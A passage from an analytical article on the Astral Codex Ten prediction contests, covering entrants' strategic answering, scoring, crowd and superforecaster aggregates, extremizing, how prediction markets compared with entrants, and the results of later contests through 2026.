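These differences gained the entry 3.1 points on Alexander, about a third of its lead over him. If all four questions had gone the other way, it would have lost only 1.3 points to him. This looks more like a set of better forecasts than a reckless bet, although Kupyn may have taken larger risks on other questions. He gave some of the credit to luck. For example, a few days before entering, he had talked to people from the Philippines and been surprised by their enthusiasm for Marcos.

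Some of the other winners described ordinary forecasting habits. Skerry gave more weight than most people to the chance that little would change, and Riekeles thought conventional wisdom overestimated the chance of events that were getting a lot of attention. These accounts can't show how common strategic answers were, because people whose gambles failed finished too low for Alexander to ask about their methods.

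### Ways to make honesty pay

Sempere and Lawsen propose replacing prizes for the top places with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. If each point of improvement in score raises an entrant's chance of winning by the same amount, entrants maximize that chance by aiming for the best expected score, which restores their incentive to forecast honestly.

It is hard to decide how many tickets a good score should earn. With answers limited to between 1% and 99%, the worst possible total on 67 questions is about 308.5. If each entrant got one ticket for every point below that, the best entry on the sheet would have about 279 tickets and Alexander, in the middle of the field, would have about 271. The best entrant's chance of winning would be only 3% higher than his, and few people would work hard for such a small advantage. A steeper reward for top scores would fix this, but as Sempere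 and Lawsen point out, it would also give entrants a reason to exaggerate again.

Their other suggestions include using many more questions, so that skill counts for more than luck, and keeping the winners anonymous, so that nobody distorts their forecasts to win fame. More questions would have helped here only if they were about different events. Anonymity would have removed the main prize Alexander was offering, which was glory. Stein-Perlman's remark suggests simply asking entrants for their honest probabilities, which would be easier but relies on their goodwill.

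Later contests still rewarded high placement and added cash prizes. Metaculus offered the top five in the 2024 contest between $200 and $1,000 each, and Astral Codex Ten announced a $10,000 prize pool in *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026).

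## What the scores showed

Alexander compared people, averages and markets on the 58 questions that had a market price. These are the scores on the corrected score sheet, where lower is better, with the share of the 508 entrants that each one beat:

| Forecast | Score | Entrants beaten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 40.2 | 11% |
| Average of the entrants' scores | 35.71 | about 34% |
| Alexander | 34.73 | 49% |
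| Simple average of all the forecasts | 31.95 | 84% |
| The organizers' aggregate | 31.77 | 85% |
| Average of 12 superforecasters | 29.71 | 97% |
| Prediction markets | 26.59 | 99.5% |
| Ryan Kupyn, the winner | 25.68 | everyone else |

About one entrant in nine would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. A few very poor entries, including one on the sheet that scored 72.14 (lower is better), make the average score worse than the typical one. The winning entry scored 29.02 across all 67 questions.

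Mowshowitz finished 54th out of 508, beating Alexander again, though he still had the advantage of seeing Alexander's numbers first. Alexander also scored the two outside sources on the questions they had answered. His quick calculation on Astral Codex Ten, which he had not double-checked, put Yglesias at the 46th percentile and Vox at the 17th. Vox lost 3.00 points on one forecast alone, its 95% probability that the Democrats would lose both houses.

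### Crowds and superforecasters

Some of the simple average's success follows from arithmetic. Suppose two people give an event 60% and 90%, which average to 75%. If the event happens, their log scores are 0.51 and 0.11 (lower is better), for an average of 0.31, while 75% scores 0.29. If it does not happen, their scores average 1.61 and 75% scores 1.39. Under the log score, an average forecast never does worse than the average score of the individual forecasts. The crowd's win over the entrants' average score of 35.71 was therefore to be expected, but the arithmetic did not guarantee that it would beat five out of six entrants.

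Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that most forecasters share. On the six questions where entrants lost the most points, averaging reduced the loss only from 11.5 points to 9.8. The average forecasts on these questions ranged from 68% for inflation below 5% to 86% for the Democrats losing both houses. All entrants had seen Alexander's confident numbers, so it is hard to know how much of the error they copied from him.

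The median superforecaster beat 84% of the other participants, doing about as well as the forecast made by averaging all 508 entries. The average of the 12 superforecasters' forecasts did better. About 1.8 points of its 2.2-point lead over the full crowd came from five questions about the midterm elections and new COVID variants, on which the superforecasters were less confident than other participants. For example, they gave a 50% chance that a new variant would exceed a quarter of cases, while the crowd gave 69%. But they did worse than the crowd on both inflation questions, giving a 73% chance of a rate below 5% and a 62% chance of a rate below 3%.

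Twelve people and a few related questions are weak evidence by themselves. The result is more convincing because Tetlock's team had already found the same thing in much larger studies, and because these people had earned the label before the contest began.

### How the organizers combined the forecasts

Marks and Neyman also tried to improve on the simple average. They published their aggregate in March 2022, long before most of the questions resolved, so they could not have adjusted it to fit the results.

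They began with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose three people give an event 60%, 80% and 90%. Their odds are 1.5, 4 and 9. The geometric mean of the odds is the cube root of 1.5 × 4 × 9, or about 3.78, which is a probability of 79%, while the simple average of the three probabilities is 77%. The geometric mean is higher because it gives more weight to confident forecasts. Moving from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11 but adds only nine percentage points to the probability.

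The next step was extremizing, which moves the combined forecast further from a starting probability. Marks and Neyman started from Alexander's forecast, since every entrant had seen it. To see why this can help, suppose Alexander gives an event 70% and two readers each know a different fact that doubles the odds. Each reader should say 82%, so their average is also 82%. But someone who knew both facts would double the odds twice and say 90%. The average gives full weight to Alexander's information but only half weight to each reader's own.

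The size of the move depends on a factor, which Neyman said worked best at 1.55 in data from Metaculus. As a formula:

final odds = starting odds × (combined odds ÷ starting odds)^1.55

In the example with three people, Alexander's 70% is equivalent to odds of 2.33. The combined odds of 3.78 are 1.62 times as high, and 1.62 to the power of 1.55 is 2.11. Multiplying 2.33 by 2.11 gives odds of about 4.93, or 83%.

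Neyman thought a group that agreed closely needed less extremizing, because its members were probably all using the same information. If both readers in the earlier example knew the same fact, 82% would already be right. He made an ad hoc adjustment for this, so the published aggregate does not follow the formula exactly.

The method helped most with inflation. Alexander gave an 80% chance that the rate would be under 3%, the entrants averaged 51%, and the aggregate was 35%, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten noticed when the data came out. Applying the formula to the average alone gives 33%. Inflation was well above 3%, so the aggregate scored 0.43 on this question and the simple average 0.71.

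The aggregate did worse than the average when the people who departed from Alexander's number moved in the wrong direction. Entrants gave an average probability of 81% to the Democrats losing at least two Senate seats, and the aggregate raised this to 87%. The Democrats did not lose two seats, so the aggregate scored 0.37 points worse than the average. It did worse by a similar amount on whether the World Health Organization would designate another COVID variant of concern.

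Overall, the method gained 0.18 points on the 58 questions and 0.49 on all 67. The Senate question alone shifted the total by 0.37 points, so gains of this size don't show that the method is better. Neyman had warned in the comments that most methods give similar numbers and that luck would largely decide which did best on so few questions. He also advised readers building their own aggregates not to look at what the questions were. Russia had already invaded Ukraine by then, so it would have been easy to choose a method that happened to favor that outcome.

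### Why the markets did so well

In March 2022 Alexander dismissed the market comparison. Most of the prices came from Manifold, where many questions had only one or two bets and prices were "wildly off everyone else's guesses". The markets then beat 506 of the 508 entrants.

Their lead over the simple average was 5.4 points, and six questions account for about 4.4 of it:

| Statement | Entrants' average | Market | Happened | Market's gain |
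|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats lose at least two Senate seats | 81% | 53% | No | 0.91 |
| Manifold Markets is still alive and active | 37% | 91% | Yes | 0.90 |
| Dow above 35,000 | 80% | 54% | No | 0.83 |
| Democrats lose their majorities in the House and Senate | 86% | 73% | No | 0.64 |
| Google widely allows remote work, no questions asked | 52% | 14% | No | 0.59 |
| Inflation below 5% | 68% | 45% | No | 0.55 |

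The markets also had some bad misses. They gave a 94% chance that Starship would reach orbit, which it did not, and only a 36% chance that the cryptocurrency Ethereum would stay above 0.05 bitcoin, which it did. The markets lost 1.8 points relative to the crowd on those two questions. Overall, they did better than the simple average on 35 questions and worse on 20, with three ties.

If the questions were independent, the variation between them would give the markets' total lead a standard error of about 2.6 points. The lead is about twice that, which would be fairly good evidence, but the questions overlapped. The Democrats lost the House, so losing two Senate seats as well would have changed the answers to both midterm questions to yes and made the markets' lead about 3.2 points.

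Without the question about Manifold's own survival, which traders on the site had little reason to bet against, the lead is 4.5 points.

Some of the other figures were not direct market prices either. For unemployment below 5% in December, Marks had a price from Kalshi, a real-money market, but it was for the rate never exceeding 6%. Manifold had a price for the right question, from five bettors. He combined the two into 73% using a conversion he admitted had no principled basis. For the number of interest-rate rises, he used 84%, which a reader had estimated from interest-rate futures prices. Many professionals trade those futures, so this figure is weak evidence about small prediction markets.

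Manifold's prices could also be erratic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander described spending play money to correct a price, which then returned to its earlier level for reasons he could not explain.

The dates of the prices matter because entrants could answer at any time from 1 to 14 February. The futures prices were from 14 February. If the organizers took the other prices at about the same time, the market prices reflected up to two weeks more news than the earliest entries, which could make a real difference. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten recalled that Metaculus had put the chance of a Russian invasion below 50% two weeks before it happened. On the eve of the invasion, a small market called Insight Prediction put it at 78%. The organizers' market figure for a major flare-up was 76%, so they evidently took that figure before the war began. The score sheet gives no dates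 for the prices or the entries, so the size of any advantage can't be calculated.

Alexander's main objection on Astral Codex Ten was that traders could research as much as they wanted, while entrants had five minutes per question. That difference probably explains less than it seems to, because anyone could have checked the Dow in a few seconds. It was close to 35,000 throughout the entry period, which should have made 80% look high. Most entrants still seem to have stayed near Alexander's 90%.

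Marks and Neyman replied that the markets also had a handicap, because most had fewer than ten participants. They thought the most likely reason the markets won was that people bet only on subjects they knew about, while the contest encouraged everyone to answer every question. The question about Google fits this explanation well, because someone who knew the company's policy could bet on it and everyone else could skip it, but nobody has shown who made those bets. If the explanation is right, markets with more informed traders should do even better, which the next year's contest could test.

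### Which groups did better

The entry form asked about politics, age, education and other characteristics, but almost none of these predicted success. Liberals did not score better than conservatives, nor older people better than younger ones. Alexander was disappointed that users of LessWrong, a site meant to teach its readers to think in probabilities, did not do significantly better than other people.

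Some of these differences did appear in the raw scores. Neyman argued for comparing percentile ranks instead, because a few very bad entries could distort a group's average. The worst total on the public sheet is 74.47, more than five standard deviations from the mean, but in a ranking it is only one place below the next worst. The advantages of liberals and older people disappeared when the organizers used ranks.

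People who reported an IQ above 150 may have been an exception, as they did almost as well as the superforecasters. But the effect appeared in the ranks only when the organizers split the entrants at 150, and the group was small. People also tend to misremember or exaggerate their IQs. Testing several characteristics and cutoffs is likely to produce an impressive result by chance, so this one is weak evidence until a new sample confirms it.

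### Later contests

For 2023, Alexander replaced the borrowed predictions with 50 questions written for the contest, with help from Metaculus, Manifold and others. The rules in Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest* divided the contest into two parts. In Blind Mode, entrants had five minutes per question and could not look at markets or at each other's answers. In Full Mode, they could research for as long as they liked and use anything they found, including the published Blind Mode answers. Skipped questions now received an average score instead of defaulting to Alexander's forecast.

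About 3,300 people entered Blind Mode and 460 entered Full Mode. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) gives the percentiles, which are set beside those for 2022 here:

| Forecast | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 49th | 88th |
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Simple average of entrants | 84th | 95th |
| Average of superforecasters | 97th | between 95th and 98th |
| Manifold (most of the market prices in 2022) | 99.5th | 89th |
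| Metaculus | not included | 99.5th |

The markets did not repeat their win. Manifold now had between 80 and 1,500 traders on each question, about 150 on average, and did worse than the simple average of the entrants. Alexander calculated that it did worse than even the median of 150 randomly chosen entrants. This counts against the organizers' explanation, although a larger market may also attract more people who know little about the subject. Metaculus matched the 2022 markets' percentile, but it has no trading. It combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to users with better records.

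The median scores in the two modes were almost the same, so research time does not seem to have made much difference to the typical entrant's score. People chose their own mode, so this was not a proper experiment, but the result still weakens Alexander's argument about the five-minute limit.

Crowds and groups of superforecasters did well in both years. The simple average may have improved because Blind Mode entrants had no common set of numbers to copy, so their errors were more likely to cancel out. The different questions and the much larger field could also explain the change.

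The second contest also gave some idea of how much luck had affected the first. Five of the top 15 entrants from 2022 took part again, and on average they finished at the 88th percentile. Luck alone would have put them near the 50th, while perfectly stable skill would have kept them in the top 3%. One of the most consistent was Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, who came seventh in 2022 and fifth in 2023. He used Full Mode to combine Manifold's prices with the forecasts of superforecasters whose answers about share prices and Bitcoin looked sensible, then adjusted the results himself.

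Exact rankings were less reliable. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320*, an ambiguity in the 2023 scoring rules produced a second list of winners. Karger moved up to first in Full Mode, and five people Alexander had not originally named as winners received recognition.

Metaculus took over the contest in 2024. It hid the combined forecast until entries closed, as its *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) explains, and scored people against each other on each of the 42 questions. Alexander announced the winners in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 369* (2025) but did not compare crowds with markets. He had hoped to arrange a fair test for 2025 against Polymarket, a large real-money market, but wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* (2025) that they never got around to it. The 2023 comparison of crowds with markets therefore seems to be the most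 recent.

The newest results are from the 2025 contest. Peter Wildeford, a well-known forecaster who came 20th in 2022, finished first out of 2,975 participants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026). Two AI forecasting bots came 9th and 11th. The combined forecast also did well again. In Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, an entrant who placed 218th out of 4,557, near the top 5%, reported a Brier score of 0.21 on 32 yes-or-no questions, while the community's aggregate scored a better 0.17. The count of 4,557 probably includes people who joined after the contest deadline.

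Readers suggested all the questions for the 2026 contest, which cover US politics, AI, international affairs and culture. As Astral Codex Ten announced, Metaculus used the forecasts standing on 17 January to decide the rankings and divide the $10,000 prize pool. It also let entrants run bots alongside their own accounts. Final results will not be available until the year ends.
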